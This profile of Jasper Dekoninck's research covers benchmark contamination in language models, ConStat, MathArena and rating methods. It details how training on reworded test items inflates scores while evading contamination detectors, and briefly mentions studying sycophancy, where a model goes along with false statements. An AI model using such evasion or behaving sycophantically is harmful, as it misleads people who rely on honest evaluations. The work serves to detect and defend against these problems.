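# Jasper Dekoninck on Data Contamination and the Measurement of Language Model Ability

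## Models trained on their own tests, and why detectors miss it

Jasper Dekoninck is a doctoral researcher in computer science at ETH Zurich who studies whether the test scores of large language models can be trusted. He belongs to the Secure, Reliable, and Intelligent Systems Lab, which works on the security, control and evaluation of these models and on their use in mathematics. Martin Vechev, who leads the lab, also founded INSAIT, a research institute in Sofia. At the lab, Dekoninck has mostly studied whether a developer can inflate a model's score without anyone noticing and, if so, what kind of test would still be meaningful. Two of his papers at the 2026 ICML conference go slightly beyond these questions. One is about generating questions that draw out bias in language models. The other, BrokenMath, is a benchmark for sycophancy in theorem proving, which is how readily a model goes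 along with a false statement that a user asks it to prove.

*Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, an early paper that Dekoninck and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2024, is about steering what a model writes, not about evaluation. At every step, a language model gives each possible next word a probability. The method combines these probabilities from several models, or from one model under several prompts, using a formula that adds what the user wants more of and subtracts what the user wants less of.

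In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the lab's mathematics testing platform, MathArena, Dekoninck and his co-authors recommend that third parties with no stake in the results run the evaluations.

### Benchmarks and contamination

A language model is a neural network (a program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers) that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers first train the model by adjusting its numbers on an enormous body of text, much of it scraped from the web. Then they fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as questions paired with good answers.

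A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, and people use it to compare models. GSM8K, for example, consists of school-level arithmetic word problems, and the score is the percentage a model gets right. Researchers usually publish their benchmarks so that anyone can run them. But text on the web gets into training data, and a model trained on the questions and answers is like a student who saw the exam paper the week before.

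This is contamination in the usual sense. Dekoninck, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Evading Data Contamination Detection for Language Models is (too) Easy*, define it by its cause. A training set D is contaminated with a benchmark D′ if the two overlap, D′ ∩ D ≠ ∅, so a single shared item is enough. A finer version of the definition concerns one item x, and asks whether x ∈ D. The choice matters in practice. Item by item, a developer can strike out the leaked questions and report a score on the rest. For the benchmark as a whole, an overlap means that the score is no longer comparable with that of a clean model, though it gives no hint of how large the distortion is. (The team's later test, ConStat, starts from the distortion instead.)

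### Four kinds of developer, and what a detector can see

Earlier work on detection had mostly assumed that contamination was accidental. Dekoninck and colleagues thought the money at stake made that assumption unsafe, and sorted model providers into four types by how they handle test data. Proactive providers take sufficient measures to keep it out of training. Honest-but-negligent providers don't include it on purpose but do too little to keep it out. Openly malicious providers deliberately train on it to raise their scores. Evasively malicious providers do this too, but also alter the data or the training to hide it.

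The team judged that most providers at the time were probably honest-but-negligent. Only three of the technical reports they reviewed described active decontamination. More often, developers checked for leaks after training and reported a second score on the questions that seemed clean. Outsiders could seldom reproduce that check, because the developers published neither the training data nor a list of the questions they had removed.

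Detectors differ in how much access to the model they need. Black-box methods use only the text a model produces, which is all that customers of a commercial service normally get. Grey-box methods also use the probabilities the model gave to each token. White-box access adds the model's weights, but in early 2024 the team knew of no detector that used them. The most powerful level, which the team calls oracle access, is access to the training data. Anyone with the data can search it for test items, although the datasets are so large that even this is hard. In practice only the developer has the data, so outsiders can't run this check on a developer they suspect of dishonesty.

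Nearly all detectors rely on some form of memorisation. A common measure is perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a passage well. A suspiciously low value for a test question suggests that the model was trained on that exact text. Such methods assume that the leaked copy was verbatim, or nearly so. Other methods depend on metadata. They check, for example, whether a model can continue a test item when given the dataset's name, or whether it assigns the questions a higher probability in their published order than in a shuffled one. A positive result from these checks is strong evidence, but ordinary shuffling of the training data destroys the order, and a dishonest provider can delete the name.

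Low perplexity alone is also weak evidence of contamination, because some questions are predictable to any model. A detector has to compare the perplexity either with that of a similar model known to be clean, which often doesn't exist, or with a threshold, which is hard to set without such a model.

Rewording the test questions before training weakens all of these detection methods. A word problem and a good paraphrase of it require the same reasoning, so a model that learns to answer one gets better at the other. But perplexity depends on the exact wording, and the model was never trained on the published wording. Fine-tuning leaves even fainter traces, because it trains the model to produce the answer when given the question, so the model doesn't need to memorise the question. Dekoninck and colleagues named this attack Evasive Augmentation Learning.

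### What happened to the scores

They tried it mainly on Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft. They mixed half of a benchmark into an ordinary fine-tuning dataset, either in its original words or reworded by another language model. They included that half once or five times, so test material made up about 2% or 10% of the fine-tuning data. They kept the other half out of training and, for comparison, fine-tuned a model without any test items.

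On GSM8K, the clean model solved 25.3% of the problems in the half marked for contamination. Training on five repeats of the original problems raised that to 60.3%, and training on five repeats of reworded versions raised it to 46.0%. The table gives Dekoninck and colleagues' five-repeat results on all four benchmarks. In each cell, the first figure is the accuracy in per cent on the half used for contamination, and the second is the accuracy on the half left out.

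| Benchmark | Clean model | Original items | Reworded items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 25.3 / 24.2 | 60.3 / 39.6 | 46.0 / 35.5 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 43.6 / 42.4 | 91.4 / 58.6 | 60.1 / 43.8 |
| MMLU, a subset (general knowledge) | 44.7 / 42.5 | 91.7 / 44.3 | 55.9 / 44.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 58.6 / 56.6 | 99.5 / 66.2 | 70.4 / 66.6 |

On the left-out half of GSM8K, which the model had never trained on, accuracy rose from 24.2% to 39.6% after training on the original items from the other half, and to 35.5% after training on reworded ones. A developer who removed every leaked question and reported the score on the remaining "clean subset" would therefore still be publishing an inflated number. But scores on the left-out half of MMLU barely changed, perhaps, as the team speculated, because each question there depends on its own piece of specific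 knowledge. Training on reworded items also did little for scores on the left-out half of TruthfulQA.

After a single pass over the reworded GSM8K items, the model scored 36.7% on the half it had trained on and 35.3% on the half it had not, so nearly all of the improvement carried over to new problems. One could call this learning, but the team counts it as contamination because the score is no longer comparable with that of a model that had no such practice. Which description is better depends on whether the improvement would also appear on a different arithmetic test, and the 2024 experiments did not settle that.

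### What happened to the detectors

To compare detectors, the team let each one wrongly flag 1% of unseen questions and counted how many leaked questions it caught. Random guessing would catch 1%. With the original items repeated five times, the best method, a plain perplexity test that Yeom and colleagues proposed in 2018, caught about 21%. It therefore missed almost four in five leaked questions even in the case of a provider who hides nothing. With the reworded items, no method caught more than 1.6%.

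Methods that test for contamination across a whole benchmark did no better. One popular method gives a score between 0 and 1 and flags contamination above 0.85. On GSM8K, the clean model scored 0.55. Training on five repeats of the original items raised the score to 0.99, but training on five repeats of the reworded items lowered it to 0.37. On MMLU and ARC, the score stayed low in every setting the team tried. Another method, CleanEval, retests a model on a paraphrased benchmark, where a model that memorised the original is expected to do worse. Paraphrasing reduced the advantage over a clean model from 44 points to 33 for models trained on the original items, but left it at 15 for those trained on reworded items.

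With oracle access, a search for any shared run of eight words found less than 1% of heavily reworded items. A method by Yang and colleagues, which has a language model judge whether two items are paraphrases, caught over 97% of the ordinary rewordings and between 12% and 50% of the heavier ones, depending on the benchmark. Dekoninck's team then removed every item that either check had flagged and trained on the rest. This evaded both checks, but the average gain on contaminated items fell to 4 points with one repeat and 8 with five. With one repeat, the MMLU score barely changed (45.3% to 45.5%).

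### How much this resembles real training

The experiments used small models and deliberate, heavy contamination. The team repeated the main experiments on GPT-2 XL and Mistral 7B, neither of which is large, and got similar results. The paper shows that a company could train on reworded tests to escape detection, but contains no evidence that any named company has done so. The team defended publishing the attack by arguing that, at worst, people would adopt a suboptimal model for some task.

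In a later study relevant to the question of dose, *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's published training data for items that match a test question in substance but not in wording. They covered all the fine-tuning data and a 1% sample of the pretraining data. Every test item in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one match, as did 76% of the harder programming problems from CodeForces. They also reproduced several developers' published filters, and none removed more than 6.5% of the matches. So the rewording that an evasive provider would do on purpose also happens by accident, and a negligent provider's usual precautions catch little of it. The MBPP result calls for some caution because typical items, such as writing a function that flattens a nested list, are common exercises in writing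 about Python.

Spiesberger and colleagues put the natural rate of such doubles at about 4 items in 10,000, a fiftieth of the lighter dose in the 2024 experiments. Fine-tuning at that rate on reworded items from MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles set in short stories, still raised accuracy on *other* MuSR items by 10 to 11 points. The rate comes from elsewhere, because they had found no natural doubles of MuSR, and a model with no practice on this type of puzzle may have had more to gain than usual. The study's larger fine-tuning runs also bear on whether such gains are real learning. Accuracy rose across a benchmark, including the half left out of training, but mostly did not rise on related benchmarks. The comparison is imperfect, since the model was close to guessing from the start on the test paired with MuSR.

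### Detectors and reasoning models

The models of 2024 mostly answered straight away, whereas reasoning models first write out a long chain of steps. Developers often fine-tune these models on worked solutions, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and receives a reward for correct results. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten detectors on such models in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*. They measured each detector by the chance that it ranks a leaked question above an unseen one, which is 50% for random guessing.

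In one experiment, they leaked half of each of six benchmarks into the first stage of training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its average score was 47.2%, against 38.4% after clean fine-tuning. The contamination was detectable at this point. The best method, which needs a reference model and assumes knowledge of the training distribution, reached 89%, and the perplexity test reached about 75%. A brief round of reinforcement learning on clean problems then lowered these to 80% and 61%, and further reinforcement learning brought the perplexity test close to chance. The contaminated model kept much of its unearned advantage, scoring 45.6%, compared with 40.5% for a model that had gone through both stages on clean data.

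Wang and colleagues traced the effect to clipping, a standard technique in these algorithms that limits how much a single sample can change the model. When they turned it off, the perplexity test lost about 2 points instead of 14. Developers use clipping to keep training stable, so an ordinary training run may hide a leak without anyone intending it.

The detectors did worse when the leak came at the end of training. Four finished reasoning models were fine-tuned further on half of each benchmark, with worked solutions. The score of one, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, rose from 48.4% to 60.1%. No detector averaged above 66% on any of the four models, and most scored around 50%. The reason, already seen in the left-out half of GSM8K, is that the models grew more confident on both leaked and unseen questions, so a method that looks for a gap between the two finds hardly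 any.

A leak can also occur during reinforcement learning. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that existing detection methods are ineffective there, because this kind of training rewards results and does not directly raise the probability of any given text. Such leaks may also matter less, since adding the benchmark questions at this stage made no significant difference to scores in the short runs that Wang and colleagues tried.

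One response has been to measure how a model's internal representations of a question change from layer to layer. Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026) do this in *LaRA* and report better detection on models trained by reinforcement learning than output-based methods achieve. This white-box approach was missing in 2024, and it requires weights that the leading commercial developers do not release. *Excess Separability* (2026) gives a reason for doubting high detection rates in general. If the "seen" texts are older than the "unseen" ones, a classifier can tell them apart by date or style, without any information about the model. When the two groups are alike, the published likelihood tests perform near chance, and the one probe of internal activations tried on such a split reached only 54.0% and 51.9% for items that had occurred once or twice in training.

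*Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on the other side, with a method that needs only the model's output. The model predicts chosen words of a document twice, once with related passages placed in front and once without. The added passages usually improve predictions for unfamiliar text but tend to worsen them for memorised text. In a patent document that a small model had trained on, they corrected 2 predictions and spoiled 11, while in a new patent they corrected 10 and spoiled 1. Across 11 open models, the method averaged 95% on the same scale at separating seen from unseen collections, and further fine-tuning mostly left the signal intact.

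That is far better than anything in the 2024 experiments, but the task was easier. The method judges whole collections of text, and the 11 models were base models without training in reasoning. The unseen collections all dated from after the models' training, which is the weakness that *Excess Separability* describes. Lau and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but point out that a difference in style would not easily explain why helpful context makes predictions worse. They call their audits of commercial models "mainly exploratory". Since the signal is memory of exact wording, rewording the test would presumably remove most of it.

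A negative result from a detector is therefore weak evidence that a score is uncontaminated, especially for a reasoning model. In 2024, Dekoninck and colleagues suggested changing the tests rather than proposing a better detector. They named three alternatives to the fixed public benchmark: tests that their makers regularly renew, private tests, and evaluation by human judges.

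## Detecting contamination by its effect on scores

Because traces of a test in a model's training are easy to hide, researchers can instead look for signs of inflation in the score itself. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev did this in *ConStat* in May 2024, a few months after the paper on evasion. They call a model contaminated if its score on a benchmark is artificially inflated and does not generalise to other tests of the same ability, whatever the cause of the inflation.

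Two cases show how far ConStat's definition departs from the overlap definition. Suppose a model's training data contained every question in GSM8K, but the model solves new arithmetic problems just as well as the published ones. Its score is a fair guide to its ability, so the model is clean under ConStat's definition. Now suppose a developer makes a thousand variants of a model, trains none of them on the test, and releases the one with the highest GSM8K score. Part of that score is luck, which won't repeat on new problems, so the released model is contaminated under ConStat's definition.

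The team also had a practical reason for the change. Training sets scraped from the whole web contain examples of almost any task, so some overlap is nearly certain, and developers could say that it made no difference to their scores. Defining contamination by its effect on scores lets others check that claim, but the verdict then depends on which second test and which other models they choose for the comparison.

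### How the test works

One cannot directly compare a model's scores on two benchmarks, because one may be harder. ConStat corrects for this with reference models, which show how hard one benchmark is compared with the other. The team chose 20 models from established developers such as Meta, Microsoft, Google and Mistral, and added an imaginary model that guesses at random. They ran the reference models on the original benchmark, D, and on a reference benchmark that tests the same ability.

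The next step converts a model's score on the reference benchmark into an expected score on the original. Write S_D(M) and S_ref(M) for the scores of a model M on the two benchmarks. F_D(x) is the share of reference models that score x or less on D, and F_ref is the same for the reference benchmark. One finds the model's percentile among the reference models on the reference benchmark, then looks up the score at the same percentile on D. The function that does both is

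H = F_D⁻¹ ∘ F_ref

and the excess, the part of the score that the comparison does not explain, is

δ = S_D(M) − H(S_ref(M)).

In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark. The matching percentile on the original benchmark, which is harder, corresponds to a score of 37%. The model actually scores 72% there, so δ is 35 points.

With so few reference models, H would be a step function. The team therefore sorts the reference models' scores on each benchmark separately and pairs the scores by rank, starting with the lowest on each. Because this matches scores by percentile, the two scores in a pair may come from different models. The team then fits a smoothing spline, a flexible curve with a penalty for bending, to these pairs.

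A different choice of reference models or questions would give a somewhat different curve. To allow for this, ConStat uses bootstrapping, which redraws both the models and the questions at random many times and recalculates δ each time. If δ̂ is the original estimate and q the (1 − p) quantile of the recalculated values, then 2δ̂ − q is a lower bound on the excess. The p-value is the smallest p for which this bound is at least zero. A low p-value means an excess of this size would be unlikely in a clean model.

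The team checked these choices in simulations with clean models. Comparing the two scores directly gave many false alarms whenever one benchmark was easier than the other. Leaving out the sorting step also gave many false alarms when the reference models' scores were noisy. The full method gave reliable p-values in every scenario the team tried.

### Three kinds of contamination

The choice of reference benchmark determines which kind of contamination the test detects. If the reference benchmark rewords the original questions, an excess means that the model learned the wording, which the team calls syntax-specific contamination. If it consists of new questions of the same kind, an excess means that the model does better on the published questions than on others like them, whatever the wording, which is sample-specific contamination. Benchmark-specific contamination is an excess over a different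 benchmark for the same task. The team considers it the least serious kind, since the model can still answer new questions in the style of the original.

GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, wrote the rewordings and about 1,000 new questions for each benchmark. For the benchmark-specific test, the team used existing datasets as references. For GSM8K, they used MathQA, a multiple-choice test of mathematical word problems.

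Only the sample-specific test reliably catches a developer who trains on reworded items. After such training on GSM8K, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters had an excess of −6.8 points in the syntax-specific test, because it did at least as well on a fresh rewording as on the original. In the sample-specific test, which uses new questions for comparison, its excess was 55.7 points.

### Models contaminated on purpose

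To test the method on models whose contamination was known, the team fine-tuned this Llama 2 model and Phi-2 on half of each of four benchmarks: GSM8K, ARC-Challenge, a subset of MMLU, and HellaSwag, which tests common sense by asking how a passage continues. They trained 70 models, varying the wording of the questions, the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. They excluded nine whose error spiked at the end of training. That left 61 models, 46 trained on the original questions and 15 on reworded ones.

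ConStat detected 89.1% of the syntax-specific cases and 98.4% of the sample-specific ones. The best rival detected 84.8% and 70.5%, but it needed a threshold tuned on questions known to be unseen, which an outside auditor would not have. The only rival that doesn't need such questions, the method with the fixed threshold of 0.85, detected 21.7% and 16.4%. All 61 models were contaminated, so the experiment could not measure false alarms, and the evidence on those comes from the simulations.

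ConStat also estimated the size of the inflation well. The team used the gap between a model's scores on the half it was trained on and the half left out as the true effect size, and the estimates followed it closely (r² = 0.94, where 1 is a perfect fit). On GSM8K, the estimate was higher than this gap for 17 of the 18 models, usually by a few points. But the gap may understate the inflation, because training on one half of GSM8K also raised scores on the other half in the earlier experiments.

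The sample-specific test missed only one GSM8K model, a Phi-2 trained at a low learning rate. Contamination had inflated its score by 6.5 points, but ConStat estimated 2.3, so the test can miss inflation large enough to matter on a leaderboard.

### Results for the models of 2024

The team then applied ConStat to public models, all since superseded. They tested each reference model against the others and corrected for the number of tests. They found no syntax-specific contamination but four cases of sample-specific contamination. Mistral-7b-v0.1 scored 39.0% on GSM8K with an excess of 8.25 points, about a fifth of its score. Llama-3-70b had an excess of 6.61 points on ARC. The other two cases, both on HellaSwag, were smaller. Meta had already reported one of them, in its 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Because of these results, the team dropped Mistral-7b-v0.1 from the reference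 set.

Yi-34b, a non-reference model from the Chinese company 01.AI, had a sample-specific excess of 6.5 points on HellaSwag and 5.0 on ARC.

The team also tested the top three 7-billion-parameter models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking to which anyone could submit a model. On GSM8K, their sample-specific excess was between 7.2 and 7.6 points in the paper's tables, but about 9 in its text. On ARC, the three models did as well as expected on new questions of the same kind, but had an excess of about 22 points over SciQ, another set of science questions. This suggests that the models were tuned to the benchmark's style more than to its particular questions. Dekoninck and colleagues suspected selection, because the leaderboard listed thousands of models and developers often merged existing models and chose the settings that gave the best benchmark scores.

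A model can also score unusually well on one benchmark without contamination. Phi-2 had an excess of 36 points on GSM8K over MathQA, the largest among the reference models. But GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning before answering, whereas the team's MathQA test required it to pick an option immediately. Phi-2 is a small model whose training emphasised reasoning, so answering immediately probably hurt its score more than it hurt most models' scores. In the test with new GSM8K-style questions, which kept the format the same, Phi-2 showed no significant excess. The 36-point gap is therefore better explained by the difference in format than by contamination.

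### Contamination that all models share

ConStat measures only how much more a model's score is inflated than the scores of the reference models. If every model has gained ten points from leaked questions, the curve H already includes those ten points and δ is zero. The team replied that people mostly use benchmarks to choose between models, and relative scores are enough for that.

Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, examined this defence using the ConStat team's released answers. They ranked 47 public models by their results on the original questions and again on the rewordings. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The correlation was 0.972 when they used the newly written questions instead of the rewordings. In a simulation, the order changed noticeably only when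 half of the models had an advantage of about 16 points on half of the questions.

That supports using the old leaderboards for rough comparisons. But the 47 models ranged from under 2 billion to 110 billion parameters, and differences that large will dominate any correlation. The result gives less support for comparing two models of similar strength, where an excess of 5 or 8 points could easily decide which one ranks higher. The method also cannot detect inflation that all the models share, as Xiao and Cheng point out, so it cannot show how much the absolute scores overstate ability.

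Their analysis also shows how much the results depend on the correction for difficulty. They required an advantage over both the rewordings and the new questions, measured against the median model, and only 3 of 188 model-benchmark combinations qualified. One was Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K, with 16.4 points over the rewordings. ConStat's curve had given the same model a non-significant excess of 2.8 points on the same comparison. Mistral-7b-v0.1, ConStat's clearest case on GSM8K, is not among the three. Its inflation was sample-specific, so a rule requiring an advantage over rewordings would tend to exclude it.

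### Gains that carry over to the reference test

Comparing scores with a reference benchmark reveals only the inflation that does not spread to that benchmark. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) measured how much spreads to rewordings. They leaked 100 GSM8K questions into the fine-tuning data of four small models and repeated the training with four random seeds. Relative to unleaked questions, accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on rewordings the models had not seen. Comparing accuracy on the two wordings would therefore miss about 76% of the effect, though the uncertainty is wide (50% to 113%). For one model, the difference between the two was in the wrong direction.

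This counts against the syntax-specific test, but much less against the sample-specific one. The ConStat experiments had already suggested the same. Among models tested on GSM8K that had detectable syntax-specific contamination, the estimated excess was on average 2.28 times as large when the team used new questions instead of rewordings. Later users have sometimes kept only the weaker test. *MathConstruct* (2025), a benchmark of olympiad-style problems that ask for a mathematical construction, compares 12 models on original and reworded problems. Only OpenAI's o1-mini deviated, by 4.0 ± 3.6 points, and the difference was no longer significant after a correction for the number of models. The benchmark's creators had altered the source problems beforehand, which is probably better evidence of low contamination than the comparison.

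New questions of the same kind can also fail as a reference. When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half of the MuSR puzzles, its accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. A sample-specific test would detect almost nothing here, because accuracy would improve just as much on new puzzles of the same type. Only a benchmark-specific test could show that the gain was narrow, but a difference in format can distort that test's result, as with Phi-2.

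Dekoninck and colleagues argued that a provider could evade ConStat only through improvements that generalise. This holds under their definition of contamination, but an actual test can check only whether improvements generalise to its reference benchmark. A provider who generated thousands of GSM8K-style problems and trained a model on them would raise its scores on both the original benchmark and the synthetic reference.

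### Synthetic questions and negative results

The sample-specific test also depends on the quality of questions written by a model. The team thinks wrong answer keys do limited harm, because they affect all models alike and the difficulty correction accounts for them. But a model probably finds its own questions easier than other models do, so the team considers the test unreliable for the model that wrote them. Related models might have the same advantage, which would hide contamination in them. Questions written by people avoid this problem, and the team later used such questions when it compared results on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, two editions of an American mathematics competition.

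A significant excess doesn't show what a developer did. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists two limitations of ConStat: it needs a defensible reference, and its evidence is statistical, not causal. The size of an excess also doesn't measure how many questions leaked, a distinction Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) draw in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* A few thoroughly memorised questions can raise a score by the same amount as many half-remembered ones.

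Shihab and colleagues mainly argue that a negative result means little unless one knows how large an effect the test could have detected. In the exposure tests they analyse, halving the share of leaked questions roughly quadruples the number of questions an auditor needs. Some of ConStat's results are inconclusive. On MMLU, for example, Llama-3-70b had an estimated excess of 3.4 points with a p-value of 5.8%, which neither establishes contamination nor rules it out.

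ConStat's definition is still useful for AI agents that can search the web, which may find the answers to a test while taking it. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) notes that definitions based on overlap between training and test data do not cover this case. ConStat's definition does, provided that the answers to the reference questions are not online as well.

### Rating models and choosing between them

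Dekoninck has also worked on comparisons that do not use a fixed test. On platforms such as Chatbot Arena, people pick the better of two models' answers to a question, and a rating system turns these votes into a score for each model. Voters may favour an answer for reasons other than quality, such as its length. In *Polyrating*, Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024) treat a model's rating in a given comparison as the sum of its general rating, an adjustment for the type of task, and terms for features such as length. The weight on length is the same for all models, so it measures the judges' bias. With human judges, length shifted ratings by about 41 points on average, while only 50 points separated the first model from the tenth.

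The system also uses votes on other tasks as a starting point for a new task, assuming that a model's adjustment for the new task is small until votes show otherwise. For one category of hard questions, this reduced the cost of collecting votes by 77%.

A related problem is choosing which model should answer a query. Routing picks one model in advance, while cascading starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one if the answer seems poor. *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) combines the two. After each answer, the method either stops or runs any of the remaining models, to maximise the expected quality of the answer within a cost budget. In the simplest case, it chooses the model with the highest q − λc, where q is the estimated quality, c is the estimated cost, and λ is the weight on cost, which depends on the budget.

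The size of the improvement depends heavily on q, the estimate of answer quality. On SWE-Bench, a benchmark of real software problems, the team judged each answer with the benchmark's own tests, and their methods beat earlier strategies by up to 14 points. On question sets where they had to estimate quality from the models' token probabilities, the gain was at most 1.2 points.

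## Testing models on newly published problems

ConStat needs a second test that the models have not seen, and the questions GPT-4 Turbo wrote for it had weaknesses. Mathematics competitions are a better source. Every year their organisers write new problems, check them for originality and publish them on a known date. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) built the *MathArena* benchmark from these problems. A model released before a contest cannot have trained on its problems, so a high score cannot come from having seen them.

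### From contest paper to leaderboard

Four of the 2025 contests the team used, with 130 problems in total, ask only for a final number or expression. They are AIME, a qualifying exam for the US olympiad; HMMT, a tournament run at Harvard and MIT; and BRUMO and CMIMC, two smaller university-run tournaments.

When a contest's problems are published, the team copies them into a standard format and checks each one by hand for errors. Each model answers every problem four times, and its score is the average. The team uses the settings each model's developer recommends and does no tuning of its own.

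On a contest of 30 problems, each problem is worth more than 3 percentage points, so small grading errors matter. A model may write a correct answer in many ways, such as 1/2 or 0.5, so a rule-based program turns the answer into a symbolic expression and tests whether it equals the official one. An LLM judge also compares the two answers, and a person checks every case where the program and the judge disagree. In the 2026 version of MathArena, they disagree on fewer than 1% of answers. The team also reviews suspiciously short outputs, because the service running the model may have cut them off.

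The leaderboard shows a warning sign next to any model released after the contest. In theory, a company could still update a commercial model in the hours or days between the contest and the test. The team considers this risk minimal because training takes much longer.

### Public contests and private tests

The other common defence against contamination is to keep the problems secret. FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, has several hundred unpublished problems by expert mathematicians, and a typical one takes a researcher in the field several hours. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert questions in dozens of subjects. Private tests can be as hard as their makers like, whereas contest organisers write for students. A secret test also stays usable for longer, because a contest is only sure to be uncontaminated for models that came before it.

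Balunovic and colleagues object that outsiders cannot check the results of a private test, and that its makers may give only some companies access. OpenAI supports FrontierMath, for example. Writing such tests is also expensive. Humanity's Last Exam needed a prize pool of $500,000 to attract questions, whereas running all the experiments in the MathArena paper cost about $2,000.

FrontierMath's history supports the worry about checking. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) announced a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 problems as corrected and 12 as removed. More outside readers might have found these errors sooner, although very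 hard problems are also difficult to check in public. Faulty answer keys mostly make scores too low, while contamination makes them too high.

Secrecy doesn't keep a test difficult, either. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 87% of the first three tiers of the corrected FrontierMath and 88% of the fourth and hardest. Secrecy is also hard to maintain. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, when Anthropic runs Humanity's Last Exam with web search, it blocks sites known to discuss the exam and marks an answer wrong if the model still seems to have fetched it from such a site.

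The two approaches can also be combined. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) collected ten research problems with unpublished solutions, tested five AI systems on them in early October 2026, and then released the problems, solutions and referee reports. Each problem can therefore be used in only one round.

### Old contests compared with new ones

New contests also let researchers measure how inflated the scores on old ones were. A model might do better on AIME 2024 than on AIME 2025 simply because the 2024 problems were easier. To correct for this, Balunovic and colleagues matched scores by percentile, as ConStat does, but used the results of human entrants instead of reference models.

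Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than their 2025 results implied. For QwQ-Preview-32B, an early open reasoning model, the gap was about 40 points. The gap was much smaller on HMMT. The team attributes this to HMMT being less prominent, which makes its problems less likely to end up in training data.

Unlike ConStat, comparing models with people can also reveal inflation that all models share. The comparison assumes that a change in difficulty from one year to the next affects people and models alike. A year with more problems that can be solved by long calculation, for example, would help models more than people. The small gap on HMMT makes this explanation of the AIME result less likely but doesn't rule it out. As with ConStat, a gap doesn't show whether a model trained on the problems or its developer selected it for its score.

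In the same experiments, the strongest models also solved most of the new problems, which is evidence that high scores were not mostly due to memory. The table compares the percentage scores of three of these models with those of the top 1% of human entrants.

| | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | Released before the contests |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | 86.7 | 67.5 | yes |
| GPT-5 (high) | 95.0 | 88.3 | no |
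| Grok 4 | 90.8 | 92.5 | no |
| Top 1% of people | 84.4 | 66.8 | |

The team's claim that the best models "vastly outperform" the top 1% refers to models like GPT-5 and Grok 4, which came out months after the problems were public. The uncontaminated evidence comes from OpenAI's o3-mini, which was released in January 2025 and cannot have seen the problems. It led the top 1% of people by about 2 points on AIME and 1 on HMMT, well within the margin of error, so it was level with them, which is still remarkable. Balunovic and colleagues say that in February 2025 they were the first to show that reasoning models' results on older contests generalise well to newer ones. This is compatible with the AIME 2024 finding, since a score can be 10 points too high and still mostly reflect real ability.

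A recent release date doesn't guarantee that a problem is new to a model. The team searched the web for earlier versions and found similar forms of 8 of the 30 problems from AIME 2025, a carefully vetted contest, and 1 of the 30 HMMT problems. For instance, the core of the first AIME problem, finding the bases *b* for which *b* + 7 divides 9*b* + 7, appears in a question on Quora. Most of the nine problems were easy, and the team judged that they did not affect the overall results.

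### The error bar on a small contest

GPT-5 averaged 91.25% on the four final-answer contests. With 130 problems and four answers to each, there are N = 520 answers. The team treats every answer as an independent trial with the same probability p of being correct, which gives the score a variance of

p(1 − p)/N = 0.9125 × 0.0875 / 520 ≈ 0.000154.

The square root of this, the standard error, is about 1.24 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of ±2.4 points.

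But four answers to the same problem are not independent, because a model that solves a problem once will probably solve it again. How much this matters depends on what is being estimated. For predicting GPT-5's score if it answered the same 130 problems again, the formula's intervals are slightly too wide, because a model's answers to one problem vary less than answers to a mixture of easy and hard problems. *Beyond Benchmarks* checked this case by simulation, and the nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 96% of the time.

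Most readers, however, want to know how well GPT-5 solves contest problems in general, and the interval is too narrow for that. If ρ is the correlation between two answers to the same problem, the variance has to be multiplied by 1 + 3ρ. In the extreme case, ρ = 1, the model either always solves a problem or always fails it, so four answers give no more information than one, and the interval doubles to ±4.9 points. The true margin lies between the original one and ±4.9 points.

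Comparing models is a little easier because they all face the same problems. To test whether one model is better than another, the team randomly swaps their paired results many times and checks whether the real difference is unusually large compared with the swapped results. On this test, GPT-5 could rank anywhere from first to fourth and Grok 4 from first to fifth. The contests could therefore separate strong models from middling ones, but could not show which model was best.

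### Why a platform replaced the benchmark

Balunovic and colleagues predicted that final-answer contests might stop being useful as early as 2026, and they were right. By May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both AIME 2026 and HMMT 2026. The contests are now saturated, so they no longer separate the best models, though they can still be used to compare small ones.

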